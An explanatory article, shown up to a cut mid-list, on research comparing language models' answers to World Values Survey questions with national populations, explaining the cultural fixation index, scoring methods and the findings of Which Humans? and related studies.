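# Language models, the World Values Survey and cultural distance from the United States

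## What is being compared, and how is cultural distance from the United States measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and are then trained further, which shapes how they answer users. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving these models survey questions written for people, very often from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of national samples on values, beliefs and attitudes. The models' answers tend to resemble those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries, and the resemblance weakens in countries whose people answer less like Americans.

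That finding requires two numbers for each country: how closely the model's answers match those of people there, and how culturally distant those people are from Americans. Both numbers depend on whom researchers survey, which questions they keep, and how they combine thousands of answers into one figure.

### The survey

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the WVS in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. Research teams have since run it in more than 120 societies, in waves roughly five years apart. Most of the recent comparisons with language models use wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

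According to the World Values Survey's record of that wave, the target population in each country is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams draw a random sample and aim for an effective sample size of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population is below two million. Teams in large and diverse countries such as China, Russia and the United States need at least 1,500. Each team translates the questionnaire into every language that 15 percent or more of the population speaks.

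In most countries an interviewer then meets the respondent face to face, reads out every question exactly as written, and explains that no answer is right or wrong. Interviewers do not offer "don't know" as an option, but they record it if a respondent says it. The United States, the country from which all the distances are measured, is an exception. Americans answered online or by telephone, and Canadians and the Dutch answered online. People may well be franker about casual sex on a web form than with an interviewer, and this could explain part of the gap between Americans and, say, Egyptians.

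The final version of wave 7 has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page of GESIS, a German social science archive. Papers on language models often give smaller totals. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses data from 93,728 people in 64 countries. The totals probably differ because the data came out in installments, the last of which added India and Uzbekistan in April 2024.

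An item is one survey question with its answer options. Some items offer two choices, such as "most people can be trusted" or "one needs to be very careful". Others have graded answers, from "very important" to "not at all important". In one item, respondents choose up to five from a list of eleven qualities that children might learn at home, such as obedience and imagination. In the items on moral judgment, respondents rate nineteen acts on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). These acts include cheating on taxes, abortion, divorce, homosexuality, a man beating his wife and the death penalty.

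A country's answer to such an item is an answer distribution, the share of respondents who choose each option. The average is one way to summarize it. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes raw counts for each country, which are not weighted to match the population but are good enough for illustration. In the IHSN's American file for *Justifiable: Divorce*, 2,571 people gave a number. A quarter of them chose 5, near the middle of the scale, and 18 percent chose 10. In the German file, 1,503 people gave a number, and 41 percent of them chose 10. The averages are 6.6 for the United States and 7.4 for Germany, but only about one in five Americans chose 6 or 7, the answers on either side of the American average.

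The European Values Study asks Europeans many of the same questions as the World Values Survey. Together, the two form the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), a dataset that covers 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. Studies that place language models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a two-dimensional chart of countries built from ten IVS items, use this larger dataset.

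Two populations can give different survey results because they hold different attitudes or because they understand the question differently. Statisticians check for the second problem by testing whether the same items correlate with one another in each country, and equally strongly. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of language models and European opinion, cites a 2016 warning by Alemán and Woods that the WVS's value scales fail both tests outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. If that is right, the human data are least reliable for many of the countries where models appear to do worst. The warning applies most to composite scores, which add several items together. Comparing countries item by item avoids part of the problem, but a word's meaning may still shift in translation.

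### Why the United States is the reference point

The United States is the reference point because of a dispute within psychology. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the label WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, to describe the societies from which psychologists draw most of their participants. They argued that people in these societies are often unusual by world standards, so a finding about American students may not apply to people in general. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more than 90 percent of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, and 70 percent come from the United States alone.

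The researchers who coined "WEIRD" also gave two warnings that matter for the language model literature, where the term appears constantly. They asked other researchers not to divide the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, since the non-WEIRD ones need not have anything in common, and not to assume that human variation runs along a single line from more to less WEIRD. A scale of distance from the United States is compatible with both warnings only if readers don't treat it as a single line that puts all countries in order.

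### How a model takes the survey

A researcher sends the model a survey question and its answer options as text (the prompt), usually through a software interface rather than the chat window, and records which option the model chooses. For *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues put the wave 7 questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 responses to each, to approximate the size of a national sample. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables to compare. For *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues used 101 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their prompt ends with an instruction to use only the listed options and, if in doubt, to choose "the closest option that best matches your view".

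Some survey items don't apply to a language model, which has no health, household income or neighborhood. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore dropped items on life satisfaction, self-rated health and local surroundings. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 prompts and reworded some of them, for example from "your life" to "human life", to make refusals less likely. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* left out some otherwise suitable questions because they were more likely to trigger the models' safety filters. As a result, the models answer a shorter survey than people did, without most of the personal questions and some of the most sensitive ones.

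Models also decline to answer some questions, and the rate varies by model. With no country named in the prompt, Wedgwood and colleagues got usable answers from GPT-5.4 in 99.7 percent of cases and from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.1 percent. Analysts drop the missing answers from the comparison, just as they drop people who say "don't know". But a model's refusals probably cluster on particular subjects, in which case the match covers only the subjects on which the model answered.

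A more important difference is what the prompt says about countries. A default answer is what a model gives when the prompt names no country or culture. Country prompting, which some papers call cultural prompting, means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. In Wedgwood and colleagues' English version, the added line is "Answer as if you are from" followed by the country's name.

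The two procedures measure different things. Default answers show which views users meet when they haven't asked for any country's views. Answers under country prompting show how well the model can portray Egyptians or Canadians on request. A model could give typically American answers by default and still portray Egyptian opinion accurately when asked, or portray it poorly even though its default answers fall between American and European ones. A claim that a model "matches" a country therefore means little until one knows which procedure produced it.

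Wedgwood and colleagues also tested two intermediate wordings. One, "I am from" plus the country, tells the model about the user but leaves open whether the answer should change. The other asks the model to predict how someone from the country would answer. The same model's answers shifted by different amounts under each wording, so the wordings are not interchangeable.

A model's "default" answers still depend on some settings, including how the program chooses each word. The model computes a probability for every candidate for the next word. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely candidate, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs give a spread of answers that can be compared with the spread in a population. Chatbot users normally get sampled answers, but many studies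 use greedy decoding because it is repeatable and takes little compute.

### Cultural distance: survey answers treated as genes

The standard source for the other number, the distance between a country's people and Americans, is *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020). Muthukrishna and colleagues adapted the fixation index (FST), which population geneticists use to measure how far two populations have separated. Geneticists record which variant (allele) each individual carries at many places in the genome. To calculate the cultural fixation index (CFST), Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each WVS item as one of these places and each answer as a variant. Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath had applied the idea to WVS data in 2009, but compared only neighboring countries.

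The calculation for one item starts from a simple question: if two people are drawn at random, how likely is it that they give different answers? Do this first with both people from the same country, for each of the two countries, and take the average. Call that Hg. Then draw both people from the two countries pooled together, and call the result HT. If the countries answer alike, pooling changes nothing. If they differ, strangers from the pool disagree more often than compatriots do. The index is the excess, as a share of the total:

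CFST = (HT − Hg) / HT

An example is an item with the answers yes and no, compared across two countries of equal weight. If a share p of people answer yes, the chance that two people chosen at random disagree is 2 × p × (1 − p).

Suppose half the people in each country say yes. Two people drawn at random from the same country then disagree with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Half the people in the pool also say yes, so the probability there is the same. Pooling the countries adds no disagreement, so CFST is 0.

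If one third of people say yes in one country and two thirds in the other, the chance of disagreement within each country is 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9. Half of the pooled answers are still yes, so HT is ½. CFST is (½ − 4/9) / ½ = 1/9, or about 0.11.

Finally, if everyone in one country says yes and no one in the other does, people from the same country never disagree, so Hg is 0. HT is still ½, so CFST is 1, its maximum.

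The same method applies to items with more than two options, where the chance of disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The overall distance between two countries is the average over all items.

(A warning for anyone who looks up the original. The accepted manuscript also prints a formula for categorical items that divides by the number of groups minus one. For two groups of equal size it gives exactly twice the value: 0.22 in place of 0.11, and 2 for total opposition, on a scale that should stop at 1. The manuscript's own illustrated cases agree with the pairwise form above. A factor of two throughout would in any case leave the order of the countries and every correlation untouched.)

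CFST compares whole distributions of answers, so it captures differences in variation within countries that a comparison of averages misses. Muthukrishna and colleagues give the example of Brazil and Turkey, which score 38 and 37 for individualism in Geert Hofstede's widely used country averages and look alike on most of his other dimensions. Brazilians nevertheless vary much more among themselves than Turks do. CFST also works for questions whose answers have no order, such as a choice between "maintain order in the nation" and "protect freedom of speech" as political priorities, where an average would make no sense.

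Before computing anything, the researchers merged similar answers. "Very important" and "rather important" became one category, and the two negative answers became another. Where a question had a midpoint, it stayed as a third category. No question kept more than four categories. The seven answers on attending religious services, for instance, became four: weekly or more, monthly or on holy days, yearly or less, and never. The researchers merged answers because societies differ in answering style. People in some places readily choose "strongly agree", while people in others avoid the ends of a scale, so an analyst cannot tell whether a stronger answer reflects stronger conviction or a habit of using stronger words. The differences that remain after merging are mostly between for and against.

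The divorce item shows how much merging answers can reduce the measured distance between two countries. With all ten answers kept separate, the raw American and German counts give a CFST of about 0.018. Splitting the scale between 5 and 6, similar to what Muthukrishna and colleagues do, lowers the figure to about 0.006. Two thirds of the difference disappears because most of it came from Germans choosing 10 more often. Germans may really be that much more accepting of divorce, or they may only be more emphatic in their answers. Muthukrishna and colleagues chose to be conservative, and they say that other researchers may prefer to keep the full range.

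They applied the method to the two WVS waves of 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries, leaving out demographic questions and those specific to a region. The list of distances from the United States is what they call the American scale. Some of its values:

| Country | Cultural distance from the United States |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 |
| Singapore | 0.038 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 |
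| Germany | 0.080 |
| Zambia | 0.083 |
| India | 0.093 |
| Japan | 0.115 |
| Sweden | 0.115 |
| China | 0.150 |
| Jordan | 0.195 |
| Egypt | 0.234 |

On the full scale, Canada is the closest country to the United States and Egypt is the furthest. Sampling error is small, with a 95 percent interval for Egypt of 0.228 to 0.241. The choice of questions has a larger effect, though not a huge one, since scales computed from a random half of the questions correlate at 0.95 with the full scale.

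The numbers look low for an index that could reach 1, and Muthukrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that people across cultures have more in common than divides them. By the standards of genetics the distances are large, though. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* puts the cultural values in the literature at about ten times the relevant genetic ones. (Regions within a single country can also stand well apart, as they do in India.)

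The scale is not linear, so a value of 0.6 does not mean twice the distance of 0.3. On a yes/no question where the two countries' yes-shares lie equally far above and below one half, CFST is the square of the gap between them, so a gap of one third gives one ninth. Egypt's value is nine times Canada's, but on items of this kind that would mean a gap in percentage points only three times as wide. The slope of a straight line through a plot of model similarity against the American scale therefore cannot simply be read as the similarity lost per unit of cultural difference, and the order of the countries is safer to rely on.

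The scale measures how far each country is from the United States across many cultural dimensions, but not in which direction it differs. The table therefore doesn't rank countries from Western to non-Western. Singapore comes before Great Britain, Zambia is next to Germany, and Sweden is as far from the United States as Japan is. Two countries at similar distances from the United States can also be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are at 0.115 and 0.102, but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

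Another country could serve as the reference point. Muthukrishna and colleagues built a second scale that measures distance from China, on which Vietnam is the closest country at 0.057. Scales measured from other English-speaking countries correlate strongly with the American one, from 0.83 for Great Britain to 0.94 for Canada. If models resemble people less as distance from the United States grows, the same is very probably true of distance from Canada.

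The American scale is still in use. In *Cultural Authenticity*, a study of how models describe national cultures, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) plotted three models against CFST distance from the United States. But the scale is based on older answers, from 2005 to 2014, while the comparisons with models mostly use wave 7. Countries that joined the WVS later have no value on the scale. Of the 65 national samples that Atari and colleagues compared with GPT, 49 had a value.

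### Three ways to score a model against a country

Studies differ most in how they measure the resemblance between a model and a country. For each country, Atari and colleagues compute the correlation, across all items, between the average human answer and GPT's average answer. A high correlation means that GPT tends to give high answers to the same items as people in that country.

Others measure Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Tao, Viberg and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), turn a model's answers to ten items into a point on the Inglehart–Welzel map and measure its distance from each country's point. Researchers can also calculate Euclidean distance without a map by treating each item as a dimension. Libovický uses a closely related measure, the mean squared difference, which is the average of the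 squared gaps on each item.

These two approaches can disagree completely. Here are four invented items on the scale from 1 to 10, with one country and two models:

| | Country average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Item 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Item 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation with the country | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Euclidean distance from the country | | 2 | 2 |

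Model A is one point too high on every item, yet its correlation with people's answers is perfect. If the items were moral ones, Model A would rate everything as more justifiable than people do, and the correlation would not show it. Model B also misses by one point on every item, twice upward and twice downward, so the two models are equally far off by Euclidean distance. Correlation depends on how a model's scores for the items relate to one another, whereas Euclidean distance increases with every miss in either direction.

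Some questions get similar answers nearly everywhere (few people anywhere defend stealing, for example), which raises the model's correlation with every country. A correlation of 0.8 with one country is therefore hard to interpret alone and needs to be compared with the model's correlations with other countries.

Both methods compare averages, which can conceal a lot, as the divorce item showed. The remaining approach compares the model's answers with the full answer distribution. For items with ordered options, Wedgwood and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps people's answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Moving an answer from 9 to 10 adds little to the distance, while moving it from 1 to 10 adds the maximum. For items with unordered options, they use total variation distance, which is the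 share of answers that would have to change, regardless of which option they change to.

On divorce, a model that answered 7 every time would have an average halfway between the American and German averages, 0.4 steps from each. By Wasserstein distance, however, it would be 2.1 steps from the American distribution and 2.5 from the German one, much further than the 0.9 steps between the two countries' raw distributions. This is because the model gives only one answer, while people in each country give answers across the ten-point scale.

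Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one response to each question in each condition. One response can never match a spread of answers, so the distances they report have a minimum above zero. For the American counts on divorce, the best possible single answer is 7, and it still scores 0.23 on the rescaled measure. The default English answers of the models Wedgwood and colleagues tested lie at an average distance of between 0.31 and 0.37 from the human distributions. A good part of that distance probably comes from comparing one answer with a population's many, and has nothing to do with any particular culture. Comparisons between countries, or between prompts, are more reliable than the size of the distance.

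Libovický also compares countries with each other using the same method, which helps put the models' distances in proportion. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. A small model from the French company Mistral, prompted to write out its reasoning before each answer, differed from the Americans by 0.022 when its answers were sampled, about as much as one Western country differs from another. With the same kind of prompt but greedy decoding, the model's difference from the Americans was 0.188, larger than the difference between any two of the six countries in the study.

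The measures don't reliably agree on which setup is best, either. Libovický also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares distributions but ignores the order of the options. Its correlation with the mean squared difference was only 0.47 across all setups, and 0.28 for Meta's Llama 3. So when two studies get different results for how American a model is, the scoring method is one of the first things to check.

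The last step is to plot each country's similarity score against its cultural distance from the United States. Atari and colleagues did this for their 49 countries and found a correlation of −.70. Because their similarity scores are themselves correlations, this result shows how steadily GPT's resemblance to people declines with cultural distance, but not how many points on the answer scale separate GPT's answers from theirs.

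## What did the first study of GPT and 65 nations find?

Atari and colleagues posted *Which Humans?* as a preprint on September 22, 2023. At the time, companies and researchers were describing language models as "human-level", and some social scientists had suggested using models in place of human participants in psychology experiments. The title challenges both ideas, because people differ so much between societies that a comparison with "humans" means little without specifying which humans.

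Joseph Henrich, the study's senior author, had earlier helped to coin the label WEIRD and to build the American scale, and the study applies both to GPT. It has apparently not been published in a journal, since Henrich's *Working Papers* page at Harvard University, which has entries from 2026, still lists it as a working paper from 2023.

The study was not the first of its kind. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes adapting WVS questions for two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, during a 2022 internship at the company. That work stayed inside Google until the thesis, but Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a similar comparison earlier in 2023. According to Johnson, they compared models' answers to WVS and Pew survey questions with national data and found the closest match with the United States and other Western countries.

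### The model and its answers

The human answers come from wave 7 of the WVS and, after cleaning, cover 94,278 people in 65 nations. The main text calls the model only "GPT", but Johnson lists it as GPT-3.5, the family behind the first version of ChatGPT and now several generations old. The team presumably asked the questions in English, since they translated them into Spanish for a follow-up.

The main text does not give the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. It also does not explain how the team treated refusals, except to say that data cleaning left 262 variables. Both could affect the results. At a low temperature, GPT would give its most likely answer almost every time, so the average of 1,000 runs would be close to that answer. At a higher temperature, less likely answers would also appear and shift the average toward them. Refusals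 would matter most if they occurred on questions where countries differ widely.

A thousand runs per question are enough to estimate how often GPT gives each answer to within about three percentage points. But the runs all come from one model and, as far as the main text indicates, one wording of the question, whereas a thousand Americans differ in age, religion, income and much else. The spread among the runs therefore shows how likely the model is to give each answer, not how much people disagree.

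### GPT as a sixty-sixth country

Atari and colleagues first treated GPT as one more country. They represented each of the 65 nations as a row of 262 numbers and added GPT as the sixty-sixth row. They normalized the variables so that an item with ten answer options would not outweigh an item with two, then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis. This procedure starts with each row as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until all the rows are joined in a single tree.

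GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. The countries furthest from GPT included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Most of this is what one would expect of a model trained largely on English text. The exception is Uruguay, which one would not expect to be so close if GPT simply repeated what Americans think. The paper's main text does not explain this result.

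The second step was multidimensional scaling, a way of drawing a map from distances alone. Sixty-six rows have 2,145 distances between them, one for each pair. The procedure places 66 points on a flat page so that the distances between them match the originals as closely as possible. The team then sorted the points into clusters, choosing the number of clusters with a statistic that compares how tightly the points group with how tightly they would group by chance.

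*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), an article based on an interview with Atari, reports that GPT fell in the cluster of Western countries. A second cluster contained more of the Asian societies, a third many Latin American ones, and a fourth many Muslim-majority societies along with some other Middle Eastern and African ones.

MacAndrew names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as the countries closest to GPT, while the paper names the United States and Uruguay. MacAndrew doesn't explain the difference. It may come from reading neighbors off the map, since reducing 262 variables to two dimensions can easily change the order of countries that are all fairly close. The evidence that GPT belongs among the Western countries is stronger than the evidence that any one of them is its nearest neighbor.

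Subjects with many questions in the WVS, such as moral judgment with nineteen, count for more in the total than subjects with one or two, so a single subject could drive the result. To check this, Atari and colleagues repeated the scaling separately for six sets of questions: core questions, happiness, trust, economic values, political attitudes and postmaterialism (roughly, whether people put freedom and self-expression ahead of order and security). The pattern was similar in all six, and GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

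### The nearest country can still be far away

Every point on a map has a nearest neighbor, however distant, and a cluster analysis places every row somewhere on the tree, even one that resembles none of the others. Finding out whether GPT was unlike all the nations requires looking beyond the map's two dimensions.

Atari and colleagues did this with a principal component analysis, which replaces the original variables with new axes, each a weighted combination of those variables, ordered from most to least variation captured. The first two axes together captured 34.3 percent of the variation, and GPT again fell near the WEIRD countries on them. But about two thirds of the variation lies on other axes, and among the first 20, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth, far from human populations in general, including Americans.

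An invented example shows how this changes the comparison between countries. Suppose that two countries are 1 unit and 3 units from GPT on the flat map, so that the second is three times as far away. Now suppose that GPT is also 5 units off the map, along a third axis on which both countries are at zero. By Pythagoras, the full distances are

√(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 and √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8.

The first country is still nearer, but the second is now only 14 percent further away. A model can therefore be nearest to Americans and still differ from them nearly as much as from everyone else. The main text doesn't compare GPT's actual distances in this way, so it is hard to tell how closely GPT's answers fit this pattern.

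The paper's abstract includes both findings, that GPT is an outlier and that it resembles WEIRD populations most. Readers who remember only the second will probably picture a model that answers like an American, which the component analysis contradicts. Atari and colleagues mention, but did not test, one possible reason that GPT is an outlier. AI companies train their models not to produce offensive or harmful text, which people do produce, so the training may make models less like any human population.

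Other questionnaires give similar results. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) compares ChatGPT with people from many countries on 13 cultural values. ChatGPT scored near the egalitarian end on power distance, which is the acceptance of unequal power. On three measures of collectivism, it scored among the most collectivist fifth of countries and regions. Its overall pattern matched none of the populations measured. Americans usually score as strongly individualist in such research, so "closest to the United States" would describe ChatGPT's scores poorly.

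### Resemblance and distance from the United States

For their main analysis, Atari and colleagues scored each of the 65 nations separately on its similarity to GPT, measured as the correlation between its people's average answers and GPT's. The −.70 is the correlation between these scores and cultural distance from the United States, across the 49 nations for which that distance was available.

Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, which means that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity across countries. If the 49 countries are treated as independent, the standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of about −.52 to −.82. The decline is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the strength of the relationship is somewhat uncertain.

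The team then made several checks. A few extreme countries can produce a large correlation even if there is no trend among the rest. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the countries, was −.72, so the result doesn't depend on one or two very distant countries. It also doesn't depend on how the American scale spaces countries out, which is reassuring because that scale is not linear.

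Atari and colleagues next checked whether geography explained the pattern. Neighboring countries often share a religion, a language or a history, and their people tend to answer alike, so Egypt and Jordan, for instance, are not really two independent pieces of evidence. If most of the pattern came from a contrast between two or three regions, the 49 data points would amount to far fewer independent ones. The researchers therefore fitted a multilevel model with random intercepts, which lets baseline similarity differ between geographical groups. The slope was still −0.90, with a standard error of 0.16, so a contrast between regions such as Europe and the Middle East is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

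The slope also gives a rough idea of the size of the decline. If it is in the original units, as the letter B in the paper usually indicates, a country as far away as Egypt (0.234 on the American scale) would have a similarity score about 0.21 lower than a country at distance zero. That is a moderate drop on a measure with a maximum of 1, though the abstract describes the resemblance as declining "rapidly". The abstract also presents the −.70 as a result for "cognitive psychological tasks", although it comes entirely from the survey of values and attitudes.

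These checks do not rule out the influence of other factors correlated with cultural distance from the United States. GPT's similarity scores also rose with national wealth, human development and internet use.

Another complication is that the WVS supplies the data for both measures. The American scale comes from earlier waves than the similarity scores, but many of the questions are the same. GPT's answers could have resembled those of any country, so the result is not circular. But a translation that changed the meaning of a question in one country would make people there seem further from Americans, and also further from GPT if its answers follow the English wording. Such errors would inflate the correlation.

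### Two tasks from outside the survey

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two psychological tasks unrelated to the WVS. In one, the triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that are most closely related. Some people pair "hair" with "beard" because both belong to the same category, which psychologists call analytic thinking. Others pair "hair" with "shampoo" because shampoo is used on hair, which psychologists call holistic thinking. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to choose by category.

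The team gave GPT 20 triads 1,100 times, with slightly reworded text. They did more than 1,000 runs because early trials suggested that some would not give a valid answer. They then compared the results with those of 31 human populations. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

A company may well train a chatbot to express tolerant opinions, but it has little reason to train it to pair "hair" with "beard". If the same skew appears in both the survey and this task, fine-tuning on contentious subjects is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the countries nearest to GPT on the task are all in northern or western Europe, so the task is better evidence that GPT resembles WEIRD societies than that it resembles Americans in particular.

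The human data are weaker here than in the WVS. All but one of the populations took the test on a website, yourmorals.org, while the Mapuche, an indigenous people of South America, answered a similar version in individual interviews. Visitors to a research website are not a national sample. They are probably better educated than most people in their countries and spend more time online, which may make the differences between countries look smaller than they are. GPT's training text may also have included published examples of the task, with explanations of what each answer means.

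In the other task, psychologists study how people describe themselves by asking them to complete sentences that begin with "I am". People in WEIRD societies mostly name personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT, again 1,100 times, to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence. The answers described a person who thinks in terms of personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, although most people in the world are not WEIRD.

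The comparison is looser than it looks in a chart, because the human participants described themselves while GPT described an imaginary third person. It is also reasonable for that person to be an English speaker if the prompt is in English. The result is evidence about whom GPT portrays when nobody specifies a country, and only indirect evidence about the model's own default answers to questions on values.

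### Mixed scales, averages and one model

The similarity scores behind the −.70 also have a technical problem, because WVS items use scales of different lengths. An item scored from 1 to 4 usually averages near 2 or 3, while many items scored from 1 to 10 average well above that. If one correlates the raw averages across all items, part of the correlation comes from the length of the scales rather than from anyone's values.

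Here are four invented items, two of each kind:

| | Country average | Model average |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 (scale from 1 to 4) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Item 2 (scale from 1 to 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Item 3 (scale from 1 to 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Item 4 (scale from 1 to 10) | 8 | 6 |

The model gets the order wrong within each pair. Its correlation with the country is still 0.82, because both have low numbers on the short scales and high numbers on the long ones. Rescaling every item to run from 0 to 1 lowers the correlation to 0.16.

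Atari and colleagues normalized the variables for the cluster analysis, but their description of the country correlations doesn't mention that step. If they left it out, the similarity scores are too high and closer together than they should be. Similarity should still decline with cultural distance from the United States, because every country used the same scales, so the length of the scales would raise all the scores by similar amounts. The downward trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single country's score.

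The paper's main text does not repeat this calculation with Americans in GPT's place, which would be a useful comparison. The correlation between Americans' average answers and those of other nations must also fall as cultural distance from the United States grows. If it falls much more steeply than GPT's does, GPT reproduces only part of what is distinctive about American opinion.

Even when a correlation is sound, the two sets of answers can still differ. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared predictions from two OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings. But in 52 of the 60 situations the two differed clearly, because the models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did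 and bad acts as worse. One of the models, text-davinci-003, is from the GPT-3.5 generation. The WVS answers could contain a similar exaggeration without lowering the similarity scores much.

The scores in the main analysis also use only averages, although the team collected 1,000 answers per question to capture variation. This probably makes the model look better than it should, because model answers tend to vary less than human ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes a comparison in which generated answers were much more concentrated than human answers, even when the prompt described the person the model was meant to answer as.

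Johnson criticizes this line of work more broadly for treating a model like a survey respondent and asking it each question once, in a single wording. The complaint about asking once doesn't really apply to *Which Humans?*, because its 1,000 sampled answers come close to what Johnson recommends, reading off the probability the model gives each option. The complaint about wording is harder to rebut. A small change in phrasing can change a model's answer, so Johnson used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each question. Repeating the same prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it can't show whether another phrasing would have put GPT closer to a different country.

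These results all come from one company's model, tested in 2023. According to MacAndrew, the team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish and got largely the same results, but the article gives no figures.

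## Does the pattern hold in newer models and in other studies?

In most later studies, models' default answers are most similar to those of people in the United States and other Western countries. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a review of this literature, lists this as a recurring result. The steady decline in similarity with cultural distance has less support. To confirm it, researchers would need default answers from a newer model, similarity scores for several dozen countries, and each country's cultural distance from the United States.

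No published study appears to combine all of these. Atari told MacAndrew about a follow-up, but without figures, so the −.70 correlation that Atari and colleagues reported still applies only to GPT-3.5. Van Liemt and colleagues used cultural distance, but not with survey answers.

Other researchers rank countries by similarity, compare a few of them, or sort them by how WEIRD they are. Sorting by WEIRDness is not the same as measuring distance from the United States, or even from the West. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), a study of WVS answers from 66 countries, classifies Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong as high-WEIRD, although they are not Western by its own definition.

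### An early parallel at Anthropic

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues published *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* in 2023, about three months before *Which Humans?* appeared. They tested one of Anthropic's models on 2,556 multiple-choice questions, a collection they call GlobalOpinionQA. Only 353 of the questions come from the WVS. The other 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which cover subjects such as politics, technology and religion.

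Durmus and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each option, instead of collecting repeated answers, and compared it with the share of people in each country who chose that option. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and ignores the order of the options. They averaged the scores over all the questions.

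The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues map the scores but don't relate them to cultural distance, wealth or other country characteristics, so they did not measure a gradient. The scores also rest on different questions for different countries, because each country's score uses only the questions Pew or the WVS asked there.

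A model's answers can be closer to Americans' than to other nationalities' and still be far from them. When people had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35 percent. Americans were the nearest of the three, but they were still 40 percentage points from the model. They were about as far from the Russians, and only 7 points from the Turks.

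On another question, about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent and gave "depends on the situation" 67 percent. The model is far from both countries here, so any difference between them doesn't matter much.

### GPT-3.5 and the five parts of WEIRD

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues came closer to repeating the original analysis in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025). They used GPT-3.5 Instruct, from the same family as Atari and colleagues' model, and wave 7 answers from 64 countries and territories. Their 47 items all come from the survey's block on social values, attitudes and stereotypes, so most of the moral and political questions are missing. By default, they prompted the model to act as an average person living in a certain country, without naming the country.

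The old model was a deliberate choice. GPT-4 tended to give one option nearly all the probability and refused more often, which would have left gaps in the data. These problems are probably one reason so few studies compare newer models with dozens of countries.

For each country, Qi and colleagues computed the Wasserstein distance between GPT's answer distribution and people's, rescaled it for the number of answer options, and averaged it over the questions. The rescaling prevents the length of the answer scales from inflating the match, which may have happened in *Which Humans?*.

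They did not use cultural distance. Instead, they scored each country separately on the five parts of WEIRD:

- Western, a yes-or-no label based on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's classification
- educated, by average years of schooling
- industrialized, by an index of industrial performance
- rich, by national income per person
- democratic, by ratings of political rights

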